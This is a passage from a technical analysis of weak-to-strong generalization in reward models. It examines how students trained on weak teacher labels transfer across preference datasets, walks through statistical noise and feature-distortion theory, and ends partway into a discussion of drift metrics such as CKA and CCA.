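Saying that these students "fail to transfer" can mean that they have low accuracy on the target dataset, that they do worse there than their teachers, or that they do worse there than a model trained on that dataset. The results differ a great deal between these three criteria.

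### Low accuracy on the target

Le and colleagues open their paper with an example of poor transfer. The Llama student trained on HelpSteer3 drops from 75.74% accuracy on that dataset to 54.42% on Anthropic Helpful, where guessing would give 50%.

Individual drops are hard to interpret because the test sets differ in difficulty. In seven of the 24 pairs, the student scores higher on the target than on its source. The Llama student trained on Anthropic Harmless scores 73.11% on that dataset and 92.72% on PKU-SafeRLHF, but this doesn't mean it learned more about PKU-SafeRLHF. All six target scores below 65% are on one of the two Anthropic datasets, where even models trained on that dataset reach only 71% to 73%.

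The averages are more informative, because they cover the same test sets on both sides:

| Model | Average on source | Average on target | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 78.0 | 71.4 | 6.6 |
| Naive student | 79.2 | 73.9 | 5.4 |
| Larger model with gold source labels | 80.2 | 75.0 | 5.2 |

All three reward models lose accuracy on a new dataset, and the teacher, which trained on gold labels, loses the most. Weak labels are therefore not the source of the drop in this study.

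### Students below their teachers

Failure in this sense is rare, since the student beats its teacher in 22 of the 24 pairs. They tie in one of the other two (Llama, Anthropic Harmless to RAIL). In the other (Qwen, HelpSteer3 to Anthropic Helpful), the student is behind by 0.04 points, or about one test pair out of 2,332.

The student's gain over its teacher is smaller on the target dataset than on the source in only seven pairs. The clearest case is the Llama student trained on Anthropic Harmless, which beats its teacher by 3.09 points on the source but has no lead on RAIL. More often the gain is larger on the target, as with the Qwen students, which have no average lead on their sources but lead by 2.1 points on their targets.

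A student's source gain is a poor predictor of its target gain. Across the 12 settings, the correlation between source gain and average target gain is 0.35, and it falls to 0.04 without Qwen on HelpSteer3, where both gains are unusually low. This supports Le and colleagues' advice to test on other datasets, even though most of the target gains are positive.

Beating the teacher is also a weak test, because the student has five to eight times as many weights and some of its lead on a new dataset probably comes from its size. With gold source labels, the larger model leads the teacher by an average of 2.2 points on the source and 3.6 on the targets. The gap may be wider on the targets because the smaller model relies more on shortcuts that fail on new datasets, but the experiments do not test this.

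### Which of these differences are larger than the noise?

Many of the gains are only one or two points, so it matters how far they could have arisen by chance. If teacher and student accuracies both have a standard deviation of 0.7 points across seeds, the difference between their three-seed averages has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.7^2 + 0.7^2}{3}} \approx 0.57$$

Based on the deviation reported for each model, 19 of the 24 target gains are more than twice their standard error. The other five are the loss of 0.04, the tie, and the gains of 0.17, 0.52 and 0.60.

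The standard deviations are only a rough guide. Of the 216 in the full accuracy table, 86 are exactly 0.72 or 0.77, and none is higher than 0.77. Estimates based on three runs each would normally vary much more.

Varying the seed also captures only part of the uncertainty. Because every run is scored on the same test pairs, it does not show how much the result depends on which pairs are in the test. For an accuracy $a$ on $n$ pairs, the standard error from the choice of pairs is $\sqrt{a(1-a)/n}$. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) gives the example of HumanEval, a programming test with 164 problems, where a model that solves half of them has a standard error of 4 points. For HelpSteer3's 915 test pairs, the standard error is about 1.5 points at 70% accuracy.

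If teacher and student made unrelated errors, adding this second kind of noise would leave only seven of the 24 target gains above twice their standard error. But their errors are surely related, because they judge the same pairs, and a pair that is hard for one will often be hard for the other. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) therefore recommends comparing models question by question and reporting the standard error of the paired difference, which is smaller when the errors overlap. Le and colleagues report only accuracies, so this standard error can't be calculated, and the number of individually convincing gains probably lies between seven and 19.

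The overall pattern is better supported than most of the individual results. All 12 students gained on average across their two targets, although Qwen on HelpSteer3 gained less than 0.1 points. The four gains above 4.9 points are too large to be plausibly explained by noise, but the difference between a gain of 1.4 points and one of 2.0 is too small to mean much.

### Falling short of a model trained on the target

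Weak-to-strong students usually fall short of the ceiling on new preference datasets. Le and colleagues define this ceiling as the score of a larger model of the same family trained on gold labels from the target dataset. The student scores lower in 20 of the 24 pairs, and the average gap across all 24 is 6.4 points. On their own source datasets, the students are only 1.0 point below the ceiling on average.

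Two things separate the student from this target-trained model: it learned from a different dataset, and its labels came from a weak teacher. Le and colleagues separate the two by inserting a third model, the source ceiling, which learned from the source dataset with gold labels. Write $m_T^{gt}$ for the larger model trained on gold target labels, $m_S^{gt}$ for the one trained on gold source labels, and $m_S$ for the student. All accuracies are on the target:

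$$\underbrace{A(m_T^{gt}) - A(m_S)}_{\text{whole gap}} = \underbrace{A(m_T^{gt}) - A(m_S^{gt})}_{\text{remains with gold labels}} + \underbrace{A(m_S^{gt}) - A(m_S)}_{\text{added by weak labels}}$$

The Llama student trained on HelpSteer3 scored 54.42% on Anthropic Helpful, 18.22 points below a Llama model trained on Anthropic Helpful itself (72.64%). A Llama model trained on HelpSteer3's gold labels scored 60.98%, so correct labels would have closed 6.56 points of that gap and left the other 11.66.

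The table gives the same split, in points, for every pair. A negative number in a "weak labels" column means the student did better than the model trained on gold source labels.

| Source → target | Llama, remains with gold | Llama, weak labels | Qwen, remains with gold | Qwen, weak labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 → Anthropic Helpful | 11.66 | 6.56 | 12.91 | −0.99 |
| HelpSteer3 → UltraFeedback | 3.81 | 4.81 | 5.55 | 4.29 |
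| Anthropic Helpful → HelpSteer3 | 11.58 | −1.09 | 13.87 | −1.85 |
| Anthropic Helpful → UltraFeedback | 5.84 | 0.98 | 2.20 | 1.50 |
| UltraFeedback → HelpSteer3 | 8.08 | 0.99 | 9.50 | −1.09 |
| UltraFeedback → Anthropic Helpful | 7.97 | 1.93 | 8.32 | −0.47 |
| Anthropic Harmless → PKU-SafeRLHF | −3.36 | −0.08 | −5.16 | 3.19 |
| Anthropic Harmless → RAIL | 0.82 | 1.75 | 4.52 | 4.21 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF → Anthropic Harmless | 7.66 | 0.65 | 8.19 | −0.40 |
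| PKU-SafeRLHF → RAIL | 9.87 | 1.95 | 10.48 | −1.85 |
| RAIL → Anthropic Harmless | 2.31 | −0.83 | 3.14 | 0.30 |
| RAIL → PKU-SafeRLHF | −7.20 | 0.82 | −7.29 | 2.38 |

The average drop is 6.37 points with weak labels and 5.22 with gold labels, a difference of 1.15. Le and colleagues also conclude that much of the drop comes from the change of dataset and would persist with gold labels.

More than half of the total drop due to weak labels also comes from the four pairs with HelpSteer3 as the source, and without them the average drop is about 0.65 points. The paper's opening example, Llama from HelpSteer3 to Anthropic Helpful, is a real failure of weak supervision, but it is unrepresentative because it has the largest such drop of all 24 pairs.

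If weak labels damaged transfer, replacing gold labels with weak ones should lower performance more on a new dataset than on the source. The average drop is nearly the same, at 1.15 points on the targets and 1.01 on the sources. For Llama trained on HelpSteer3, the drop grows from 3.60 points on the source to 4.81 and 6.56 on the targets. For Qwen trained on the same data, it shrinks from 6.55 points to 4.29 on one target, and on the other target Qwen scores higher with weak labels than with gold ones.

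In nine of the 24 pairs, weak labels gave a better result on the target than gold labels. Some of these differences are small enough to be noise, but there are plausible reasons for a real effect. Gold labels are 0 or 1 even when annotators could easily have chosen the other response, whereas a teacher's soft label of 0.55 indicates that the choice is close. Gold labels can also contain annotators' mistakes, which a student can fit over three passes through the data, while a teacher cannot reproduce such a mistake on a pair of responses it has never seen. The "added by weak labels" part of the gap therefore combines the harm from the teacher's errors with a possible benefit from softer labels. Training another copy of the model on the teacher's labels rounded to 0 or 1 would help separate the two.

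### Helpfulness transfers worse than harmlessness, with an exception

The part of the gap that remains with gold labels averages 8.4 points on the helpfulness datasets and 2.0 on the harmlessness datasets. Weak labels widen the gap by about the same amount in both categories, 1.3 and 1.0 points.

The contrast depends heavily on PKU-SafeRLHF. All four transfers into it have a negative gap under gold labels, so the larger model does better on PKU-SafeRLHF's test set after training on a different dataset. A Llama model trained on RAIL scores 96.48% there, against 89.28% for one trained on PKU-SafeRLHF itself. Even the one-billion-parameter teacher trained on RAIL scores 93.62%. Without these four pairs, the harmlessness average rises from 2.0 to 5.9 points, which is still below the helpfulness average.

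It is unclear why training on PKU-SafeRLHF prepares a model less well for the PKU-SafeRLHF test than training on RAIL does. The PKU-SafeRLHF training labels may contain errors that a model can learn in three passes. That would fit the result for the naive Llama student, which never saw the gold labels for its half of the data but beats the Llama ceiling on PKU-SafeRLHF by 1.55 points. Whatever the cause, the target-trained model is an imperfect reference on PKU-SafeRLHF, and the overall average loss of 5.22 points is lower than the 7.4-point average for the 20 pairs with other targets.

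The reference can also be too high, because a model trained on the target dataset learns that dataset's labelling rule and shortcuts along with whatever is generally true about good responses. A student trained on other data could not match it fully, and matching it would be undesirable where the target's labels reflect a shortcut. The gap with gold labels therefore measures both how different the two datasets are and how badly the model generalises.

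### Other evidence on label errors

Experiments that flip labels at random also suggest that reward models tolerate many wrong labels. Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, trained reward models on four preference datasets after flipping 30% of the labels. Three of the datasets overlap with those in the 2026 study: UltraFeedback, PKU-SafeRLHF, and Anthropic's combined helpfulness and harmlessness data. The models kept between 79% and 95% of their best accuracy. A model that scores 70% at its best would keep 71% of that by guessing, so the weakest result, for a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on Anthropic's data, may be close to chance. On UltraFeedback, however, every model kept at least 93%.

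*Aligning to Illusions* (2026) reports a similar experiment on Anthropic's data. Swapping 10% of the labels lowered accuracy by only 0.9 points. The gap between the two responses' scores was more sensitive to wrong labels. For one of the two models, it halved once about 16% of the labels were wrong.

Accuracy can survive while the score gap shrinks because random flips leave the majority intact. Suppose annotators would prefer response A with probability $p$, and someone flips each label with probability $\varepsilon$. The share of labels that favour A becomes

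$$p' = (1-\varepsilon)\,p + \varepsilon\,(1-p) = \varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)\,p$$

With $p = 0.8$ and $\varepsilon = 0.3$, the probability that a label favors A is 0.62. A model that learned this probability exactly would still rank A first, but under the Bradley–Terry model its score gap would fall from 1.39 to 0.49. The ranking reverses only when more than half of the labels are flipped.

Unlike random label flips, a weak teacher's errors tend to fall on particular kinds of response, and most of its labels for those responses can be wrong. Burns and colleagues say such errors are much harder to handle than uniform noise. They also simulated different kinds of teacher error and found that students generalised better when the errors were harder to imitate. The flipping experiments show that a high rate of random errors need not do much damage, but a weak teacher with the same error rate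 could do more.

Reward models trained without a weak teacher provide independent evidence that gold labels from one dataset have limited value on another. Shen, Sharma and Qin varied the amount of training data and tested the resulting models on RewardBench, which covers chat, reasoning and safety. More data improved accuracy on the dataset it came from, but often did not improve RewardBench scores and sometimes lowered them. In one comparison, 10,000 examples from PKU-SafeRLHF beat 140,000 from Anthropic. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* found that much of what reward models memorised from human choices was pairs where the person had a strong preference, which should have been the easiest to get right from general rules.

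Reward models trained on gold labels can still transfer well, however. *Generalization Analogies* (2023) tested LLaMA reward models on 69 changes of dataset and found that they generalised remarkably well across the most extreme ones. This was partly because the models tended to prefer responses with low perplexity, meaning text that a language model can easily predict. That preference is enough for good transfer if the better response is usually the more predictable one in both datasets. Many of the datasets contained text generated with ChatGPT, which might make this more likely. How much a reward model loses seems to depend on what the two datasets have in common, so the 5.22-point loss is specific to these six datasets.

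Weak labels matter more when the teacher has to label unfamiliar data. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) trained a teacher on ordinary ImageNet photographs, had it label images with one of 19 kinds of corruption, and then trained and tested the student on the corrupted images. The student did worse than its teacher on 11 of the 19 kinds. In Le and colleagues' experiments, the teacher only labels data from the dataset it trained on, and the shift to new data comes after the labelling. Their low estimate of the harm from weak labels therefore applies to a supervisor working on familiar material. A human supervising more capable systems would often have to judge material that is both unfamiliar and difficult.

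## Why could fine-tuning on one dataset damage features that transfer?

Le and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning causes part of the loss on new datasets. They think the pretrained model's hidden states already contain much of what is needed to judge many kinds of response, and that training on a single dataset shifts them towards whatever predicts that dataset's labels. Earlier work on image classifiers made this idea precise and found that fine-tuning can hurt performance on new data even when every training label is correct. This fits the reward-model results, where about four fifths of the shortfall on a target dataset would remain with gold labels. Theories of weak-to-strong learning are less informative here, because most of them assume that the features stay fixed or that the test data resemble the training data.

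### How a new head distorts the features it reads

A network's features are the numbers it computes from an input and passes to its head. In a reward model, they are the final hidden state. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) compares two ways of adapting a pretrained network to a new task: linear probing, which freezes the network and trains only a new head, and full fine-tuning, which trains the head and the network together.

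They analysed a network simple enough for exact results. It predicts $v^\top B x$, where the matrix $B$ turns the input $x$ into features and the vector $v$ is the head. With a squared loss on training inputs $x_i$ and labels $y_i$, the gradient for the features is

$$\nabla_B L = 2\sum_i \left(v^\top B x_i - y_i\right) v\, x_i^\top$$

Every term in the gradient ends in a training input. If a direction $u$ is at right angles to all the training inputs, then $x_i^\top u = 0$ for every $i$, and gradient descent leaves the features $Bu$ unchanged from pretraining. The features change only in directions that the training data cover. The model has just one head, which adapts to the changed features. On inputs in the other directions, the model applies that same head to features that have not changed. Kumar and colleagues call this uneven change feature distortion.

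An example with two input dimensions shows how fine-tuning can damage a feature. Suppose the correct output is $x_1 + x_2$, so the true weights are $w = (1, 1)$. Pretraining has produced a single feature with weights $(0.707, 0.707)$, which points in exactly the same direction as $w$. All the fine-tuning data are at $x = (1, 0)$ with label 1.

A linear probe can change only $v$. It fits the label when $0.707v = 1$, so $v = 1.414$ and the overall weights are $(1, 1)$. The probe is also correct on the second axis, although its training data had no examples there.

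Full fine-tuning starts with an untrained head, $v = 0$, and feature weights $b_1 = b_2 = 0.707$. The second weight has no gradient and stays put. Under gradient flow, which is gradient descent with vanishingly small steps, the other two numbers follow

$$\frac{dv}{dt} = 2(1 - v b_1)\,b_1, \qquad \frac{db_1}{dt} = 2(1 - v b_1)\,v$$

Multiplying the first equation by $v$ and the second by $b_1$ makes the right-hand sides equal, so $v^2 - b_1^2$ stays at its initial value of $-0.5$. Training ends when $v b_1 = 1$, and the only positive values that meet both conditions are $v = 0.884$ and $b_1 = 1.132$. On the second axis, the model then predicts $0.884 \times 0.707 = 0.625$ instead of 1.

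The head stops growing too soon because $b_1$ has also grown and supplies part of the output that the head would otherwise supply. The feature on the second axis has not moved, yet the prediction there is wrong. A hidden state can therefore stay the same on new texts while the score computed from it gets worse, which makes it harder to explain failures by measuring drift. Stopping training early makes the prediction in this example worse, since $v$ is still rising towards 0.884.

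The result depends on where the head starts:

| Training method | Final head | Final feature weights | Prediction on first axis | Prediction on second axis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 1.414 | (0.707, 0.707) | 1 | 1 |
| Fine-tuning, head starts at 0 | 0.884 | (1.132, 0.707) | 1 | 0.625 |
| Fine-tuning, head starts at 1 | 1.132 | (0.884, 0.707) | 1 | 0.800 |
| Linear probe, then fine-tuning | 1.414 | (0.707, 0.707) | 1 | 1 |

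In the last row, the probe has already brought the training error to zero, so the gradient is zero and fine-tuning changes nothing. Kumar and colleagues recommend linear probing then fine-tuning (LP-FT) for this reason. Anchoring instead penalises $b_1$ for moving away from 0.707.

### The assumptions behind the theorem

Kumar and colleagues prove a general lower limit on the error of full fine-tuning outside the training distribution:

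$$\sqrt{L_{\text{ood}}} \;\ge\; \sqrt{\sigma_{\min}(\Sigma)}\left(\frac{\cos\theta_{\max}}{\sqrt{k}}\cdot\frac{\min\left(\varphi,\ \varphi^2/\lVert w\rVert\right)}{(1+\lVert w\rVert)^2} - \epsilon\right)$$

Here $\sigma_{\min}(\Sigma)$ measures how far the test inputs extend in the direction where they vary least, $k$ is the number of features, and $\varphi$ and $\epsilon$ are the errors of the starting head and the pretrained features. The cosine is larger when the pretrained features reach further into directions that the training data do not cover. In the example, with test inputs spread evenly in all directions, the lower limit is 0.24 and the actual root-mean-square error is 0.375. (The theorem requires a spare input dimension, so this calculation adds a third one that does not affect the correct output.) The limit holds throughout training, so stopping early cannot bring the error below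 it.

Fine-tuning does worse than the probe mainly when the pretrained features are good, meaning that $\epsilon$ is small, and the shift is large, with test inputs that reach into directions the training data left out. If the pretrained features are poor, fine-tuning can be the better choice. If the pretrained feature in the example is $(0.6, 0.8)$, about 8 degrees off the true one, the probe predicts 1.33 on the second axis and fine-tuning predicts 0.73, which is closer to the correct value of 1. With $(0.8, 0.6)$, the predictions are 0.75 and 0.51, so the probe is closer. Kumar and colleagues subtract $\epsilon$ in their formula because the two kinds of error can cancel in this way, though they consider it unlikely.

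"Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution" has a proof for linear probing followed by fine-tuning (LP-FT) only when the pretrained features are perfect. A linear probe alone would be enough in that case, and the paper presents the proof as a first step.

### The image experiments of 2022

Kumar and colleagues tested the prediction on image classifiers, using ResNet-50 networks and a vision transformer, with ten test sets that differed from the training data. These are their average accuracies:

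| Method | In-distribution | Out-of-distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Linear probing | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| LP-FT | 85.7% | 68.9% |

The difference was largest when networks trained on sketches had to classify photographs, clip art and paintings of the same objects. Fine-tuning got 55.5% of these right and linear probing got 79.7%. As the theory predicts, fine-tuning did better when the test data closely matched the training data or the pretrained features were worse. It was more accurate on only two of the ten test sets, both designed to replicate the original data. It also did better on new kinds of animal, by 71% to 66%, when Kumar and colleagues switched to a pretrained network with worse features.

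The feature measurements support the theory less clearly. On the animal dataset, fine-tuning moved the features by an average of 0.0188 for images like the training data and 0.0167 for new kinds of images. In the theory, features do not move in directions the training data does not cover, but the features of new images moved 89% as far as those of familiar ones. LP-FT moved both by about a twentieth as much. Its advantage could come from moving the features less overall as well as from a better match between old and new features.

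### From image classifiers to reward models

A reward model puts a new linear head on a pretrained network, the setup that can cause this damage. The argument changes slightly because reward models learn from pairs of responses. If the score is $v^\top B x$, the gap between two responses is $v^\top B(x_A - x_B)$, so whatever the responses share cancels out. Training therefore covers only the directions in which paired responses differ. HelpSteer3 probably has few pairs that compare a refusal with a compliant answer, so it would cover that difference poorly.

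Distortion also does less harm when only the ranking matters. In the example, the fine-tuned weights are $(1, 0.625)$ and the true ones are $(1, 1)$. The model still correctly ranks a pair that differs only on the second axis, because 0.625 is positive. It makes mistakes when each response scores higher on a different axis and the true gap between them is small. If differences between responses pointed in all directions equally often, the model would rank 7% of pairs incorrectly.

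Gold labels could cause more distortion than a teacher's soft labels. With a gold label of 1, widening the gap always lowers the loss, whereas with a soft label of 0.73 the loss is lowest at a gap of 1. The value of $v^2 - b_1^2$ stays at $-0.5$ under any loss that depends on the predicted gap, including the Bradley–Terry loss. If training continues until the gap on the first axis is 3, a probability of 0.95, the weights become $(3, 1.17)$. The second axis then has 39% as much weight as the first, down from 62.5%, and the model misorders 13% of pairs. This may be one reason weak labels transferred better than gold ones in nine of the 24 source–target pairs that Le and colleagues tested, although they did not check this explanation.

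Other parts of the theory fit reward models badly. Llama's final hidden state has 4,096 numbers, and every source dataset except RAIL gives the student more training pairs than that, so the training data can leave few directions in the final layer completely uncovered, though it may barely cover many. Kumar and colleagues point out that in some theories of deep networks the input has one dimension per weight, which would mean far more uncovered directions, but they leave that extension to future work.

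LoRA breaks the exact result in another way. One of its two thin matrices usually starts with random numbers and the other with zeros. The random matrix gives nonzero outputs even for inputs in directions outside the training data, so once training changes the zeros, the features for those inputs change too. However, Kumar and colleagues cite evidence that updating only a small part of a network helps under distribution shift, so LoRA may reduce the damage even though their theorem does not cover it.

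The most important difference is that the theory assumes one correct labelling rule for all data. The label "bear" is correct for both a photo and a painting of a bear, but preference datasets can have conflicting labelling rules, and preserving the features does not resolve those conflicts.

### What the misfit theorem guarantees

None of this depends on a weak teacher. The best-known guarantee for weak-to-strong learning comes from *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, which considers a student that trains only a head on frozen features. Write $g(x)$ for the correct output, $t(x)$ for the teacher's and $s(x)$ for the student's. Under the theorem's conditions,

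$$\mathbb{E}\left[(s-g)^2\right] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\left[(t-g)^2\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[(s-t)^2\right]$$

The last term is the misfit, so the student's gain is at least as large as its disagreement with the teacher.

The proof uses the set of functions that the student can produce by changing its head. This set must contain the correct function and be convex, meaning that any weighted average of two functions in it is also in it. Training picks the function in the set closest to the teacher. The angle at the student between the teacher and the correct function is then at least 90 degrees, because otherwise a small step towards the correct function would bring the student closer to the teacher while staying in the set. The squared distance from the teacher to the correct function is therefore at least the sum of the squared distances from the student to each of them, which gives the inequality.

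Suppose a dataset contains two equally common kinds of response, both of which deserve a score of 1. The teacher gives 1 to the first kind and 0.4 to the second. The student's frozen features do not distinguish the two kinds, so it must give both the same score, and its best fit to the teacher is 0.7. The teacher's mean squared error is 0.18, and the mean squared difference between the student's and teacher's scores is 0.09. The student's own error equals the first number minus the second, which is also 0.09.

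On a dataset that contains only the first kind of response, the teacher makes no errors, while the student's error is still 0.09. The student does worse than its teacher whenever more than three quarters of the test responses are of the first kind. The theorem defines all three quantities on a single distribution, so its guarantee does not extend to other distributions.

Letting the features change removes the guarantee even on the original data. If fine-tuning teaches the student to distinguish the two kinds of response, it can score them 1 and 0.4, as the teacher does. The misfit and the gain are then both zero, because the student did better than its teacher only because its fixed features prevented it from copying the teacher's mistake. The proof also no longer applies, since the set of functions the student can reach with trainable features is generally not convex.

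A second version of the theorem allows the best head to miss the correct function by some error $\varepsilon$, but adds a term that grows with $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. The paper's experiments include cases where this error is large. When the better network taught the worse one in simulations, the student did worse than its teacher by about as much as the two disagreed. The same happened when a larger student network had too little pretraining data and ended up with worse features than its smaller teacher. Disagreement with the teacher indicates a gain only if the student's features are better than the teacher's, and distortion could make that false on a new dataset.

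Tests on molecules, student essays and French reviews matched the theory closely, but they all trained a linear layer on a fixed representation. The theorem is also about squared error, whereas reward models learn from a cross-entropy loss.

### Training too long on weak labels

*Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) extends the misfit theorem to a loss based on KL divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. The main version reverses the order in which teacher and student appear in the divergence in ordinary training, and the usual order needs an additional assumption. The main version still assumes a convex set of heads and fixed features.

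They also prove a result for classification that does not need the convex set. Let $L_s$ and $L_t$ be the student's and teacher's divergence from the correct probabilities, and let $D$ be the teacher's divergence from the student. Then

$$\left|L_s - L_t\right| \;\le\; C\sqrt{D}$$

for some constant $C$. Training on weak labels pushes $D$ down, so the better it works, the closer the student must come to its teacher's level of error. The student can beat the teacher by a wide margin only if it fails to imitate it closely. The inequality does not say which of the two is better, so the student could also end up slightly worse.

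They tested this on reward models from the GPT-2 and Pythia families, using a harmlessness dataset split into three sets of 4,000 pairs. The smallest model in each family taught the larger ones. As the students made more passes through the data, their accuracy fell towards the teacher's. The largest GPT-2 student's accuracy fell below its teacher's 90.95%, which they attribute to overfitting the weak labels.

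These students were never tested on a second dataset. On a target dataset, the inequality would involve the disagreement between student and teacher on that dataset, which training on the source does not directly reduce. A student could match its teacher on every source pair and still differ from it greatly on other data, which could make the student better or worse than the teacher there. The result is a reason to worry about the three passes that Le and colleagues use, but it does not show that extra passes harm transfer.

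### Pretraining as a starting point

In the 2026 paper that tested hundreds of pretraining snapshots, Yao and colleagues also prove why a student might need pretraining. In their model, the student has to learn one direction, an unknown unit vector $v_*$ that determines the correct output $f(v_*^\top x)$. The teacher uses a different vector, and the student updates its own vector $w$ by gradient descent on the teacher's labels. The inputs vary most along one direction, and finding it with principal component analysis stands in for pretraining.

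Without this step, the student starts in a random direction, which in a space with many dimensions is almost at right angles to the correct one. If the function $f$ is hard enough and the number of examples is proportional to the number of dimensions, the student makes essentially no progress even with correct labels. This part adapts an earlier result by other researchers.

With pretraining, the student can start in a region around the correct direction where

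$$\langle \nabla L_{\text{weak}}(w),\, w - v_*\rangle \;\ge\; \mu\lVert w - v_*\rVert^2 - \phi\lVert w - v_*\rVert$$

The left side is positive when a gradient step moves $w$ towards the truth. The constant $\mu$ is the strength of the pull towards the truth, and $\phi$ is an upper bound on the bias from the teacher's errors. The pull is stronger than this bias when the student is further than $\phi/\mu$ from the correct direction. Yao and colleagues prove that if a student starts in this region, it very probably stays there, and the upper bound on its expected error falls at first and then levels off.

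The theorem can show that the student beats its teacher only if the teacher lies outside the region. The weak loss is zero at the teacher's vector, so its gradient is zero there too. For a teacher inside the region, the inequality therefore puts the teacher's squared distance from the truth at $\phi^2/\mu^2$ or less, while the final upper bound on the student's squared distance includes a term of $2\phi^2/\mu^2$. The guaranteed region is also very small, between 0.6 and 6.1 degrees around the truth for the three functions calculated, although in simulations it extended to about 50 degrees.

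In those simulations, students that started well soon beat the teacher, but longer training brought their error back towards the teacher's. As in Le and colleagues' hypothesis, training on weak labels wears away an advantage that came from pretraining. However, the simulated model has no separate head and features, and its test data come from the same distribution as its training data. The experiments with real language models froze the hidden states, so they could not show whether fine-tuning damages them.

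### When the test data contain a different mix

*Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (Liu, Dong and Lei, 2025) considers test data that can differ from the training data. A spurious correlation is the kind of pattern that a shortcut relies on. In the paper's example, a classifier learns to tell cows from camels. Most cows in the training images stand in pastures and most camels in deserts, so the classifier can partly rely on the background. Animals in unusual places are a minority group, and the size of that group varies between datasets.

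The theory compares the expected error of the teacher and the student, over and above the unavoidable noise in the labels. If the student has plenty of examples with weak labels, these errors approach

$$\text{teacher: } \sigma_y^2\gamma_z\left(p_T + \frac{\lVert(\eta_t-\eta_\ell)\,\mu_T\rVert^2}{\sigma_\xi^2}\right)$$

$$\text{student: } \sigma_y^2\gamma_z\left(p_{T\wedge S} + \frac{\lVert(\eta_u-\eta_\ell)\,\mu_T + (\eta_t-\eta_u)\,\Xi\mu_S\rVert^2}{\sigma_\xi^2}\right)$$

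- $\eta_\ell$, $\eta_u$ and $\eta_t$ are the minority group's share of the teacher's training data, the student's training data and the test data.
- $\sigma_y^2$ is the noise in the gold labels, and $\gamma_z$ is the number of features that really determine the answer, divided by the number of gold-labelled examples.
- $p_T$ reflects how many dimensions the teacher uses to represent the group, and $p_{T\wedge S}$ how many of these the student picks up from the teacher's labels. The second number is smaller if the two models represent the group differently.
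- $\mu_T$ and $\mu_S$ measure how far apart the groups are in each model's features, $\Xi$ measures how far those features overlap between the two models, and $\sigma_\xi^2$ is the spread within a group.

The first term in each bracket comes from label noise and the second from the changing mix of groups. Suppose the minority makes up 40% of the teacher's data, 10% of the student's and 50% of the test data, and the models' group features do not overlap. Let $r = \lVert\mu_T\rVert^2/\sigma_\xi^2$. The teacher's bracket is $p_T + 0.01r$ and the student's is $1 + 0.09r$. With $p_T = 2$ and $r = 20$, the brackets equal 2.2 and 2.8, so the student does worse than its teacher no matter how many weak labels it has.

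Liu and colleagues tested the theory on four image datasets with five pretrained vision models. When the teacher had trained on imbalanced data, students gained on all four datasets if their own data had the same imbalance, but gained less as their data became more balanced. When the teacher had trained on balanced data, more balanced data helped the student. Gains were therefore larger when the two training sets matched more closely, as the formula predicts.

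Le and colleagues take the teacher's and the student's data from the same source dataset, so $\eta_u$ and $\eta_\ell$ should be almost equal, and only $\eta_t$ changes on a target. The teacher's second term is then $(\eta_t - \eta_\ell)^2\lVert\mu_T\rVert^2/\sigma_\xi^2$, and the student's has $\Xi\mu_S$ in place of $\mu_T$. If the two models represent the groups differently, the student's term is smaller. Both models then get worse as the target moves away from the source, but the teacher gets worse faster, so the student's lead grows. The naive students' results follow this pattern, with their average lead rising from 1.2 points on the source datasets to 2.4 on the targets.

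This match is encouraging but loose. The theory predicts squared error, not accuracy. It also does not cover feature distortion, because it keeps the features fixed, as did the image experiments, which trained only the head. Finally, the theory assumes that the same features determine the correct answer in every group.

Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues (2025), in *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization*, analyse a change in how answers depend on prompts. In their model, a hidden concept determines which answer fits a prompt. The source and target have the same prompts but a different mix of concepts, much as two annotation teams might give different weight to safety and usefulness. The student trains on source data together with a weak teacher's labels for the target. Somerstep and colleagues prove that some error remains even with unlimited data, because both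 the source data and the weak labels are biased. A student can still beat its teacher, so the result does not contradict the misfit theorem. Le and colleagues' students get no target labels, not even weak ones. Preserving the pretrained features would not remove this error, because it comes from the labels.

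## Does measured drift explain the failure?

Representation drift may contribute to poor transfer, but the evidence is thin. Le and colleagues found that a student trained to stay closer to the pretrained model did better on new datasets. However, another of their students drifted more and transferred almost as well. In other researchers' experiments, reward models whose hidden states were unchanged usually did worse than fine-tuned ones.

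### Measuring drift with CKA and CCA

Researchers measure drift by running the same texts through the pretrained and fine-tuned models and comparing the hidden states at a given layer. Two models can encode the same information in different coordinates, so most measures compare patterns across many texts instead of subtracting one vector from another.

A common choice is linear centered kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed for comparing networks. Let $X$ hold the pretrained model's hidden states, with one row per text and one column per dimension, and let $Y$ hold the fine-tuned model's. After subtracting each column's mean,

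$$\text{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^\top X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F}$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. This is the same as making a table for each model of how similar every text is to every other text, using dot products, and then taking the cosine between the two tables. CKA is 1 if the tables match up to a scale factor and 0 if they have nothing in common. Rotating all the vectors together or multiplying them all by the same number has no effect on it. The drift, or CKA distance, is 1 minus the CKA.

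Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds the pair of directions, one in each model's hidden states, along which the texts' positions correlate most strongly. It then finds the next best pair, uncorrelated with the first, and so on. A simple CCA score is the average of these correlations. Unlike CKA, this score does not depend on how much the hidden states vary along each direction, so directions with little variation count as much as those with a lot.

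The two can behave very differently. Suppose a model represents each of four responses with two numbers, one for topic and one for quality. The first two responses answer one prompt, the last two answer another, and the better response comes first in each pair. The topic values are (3, 3, −3, −3) and the quality values are (1, −1, 1, −1).

| Effect of fine-tuning | CKA distance | CCA distance | Pairs a linear head can rank correctly |
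|---|---|---|---|
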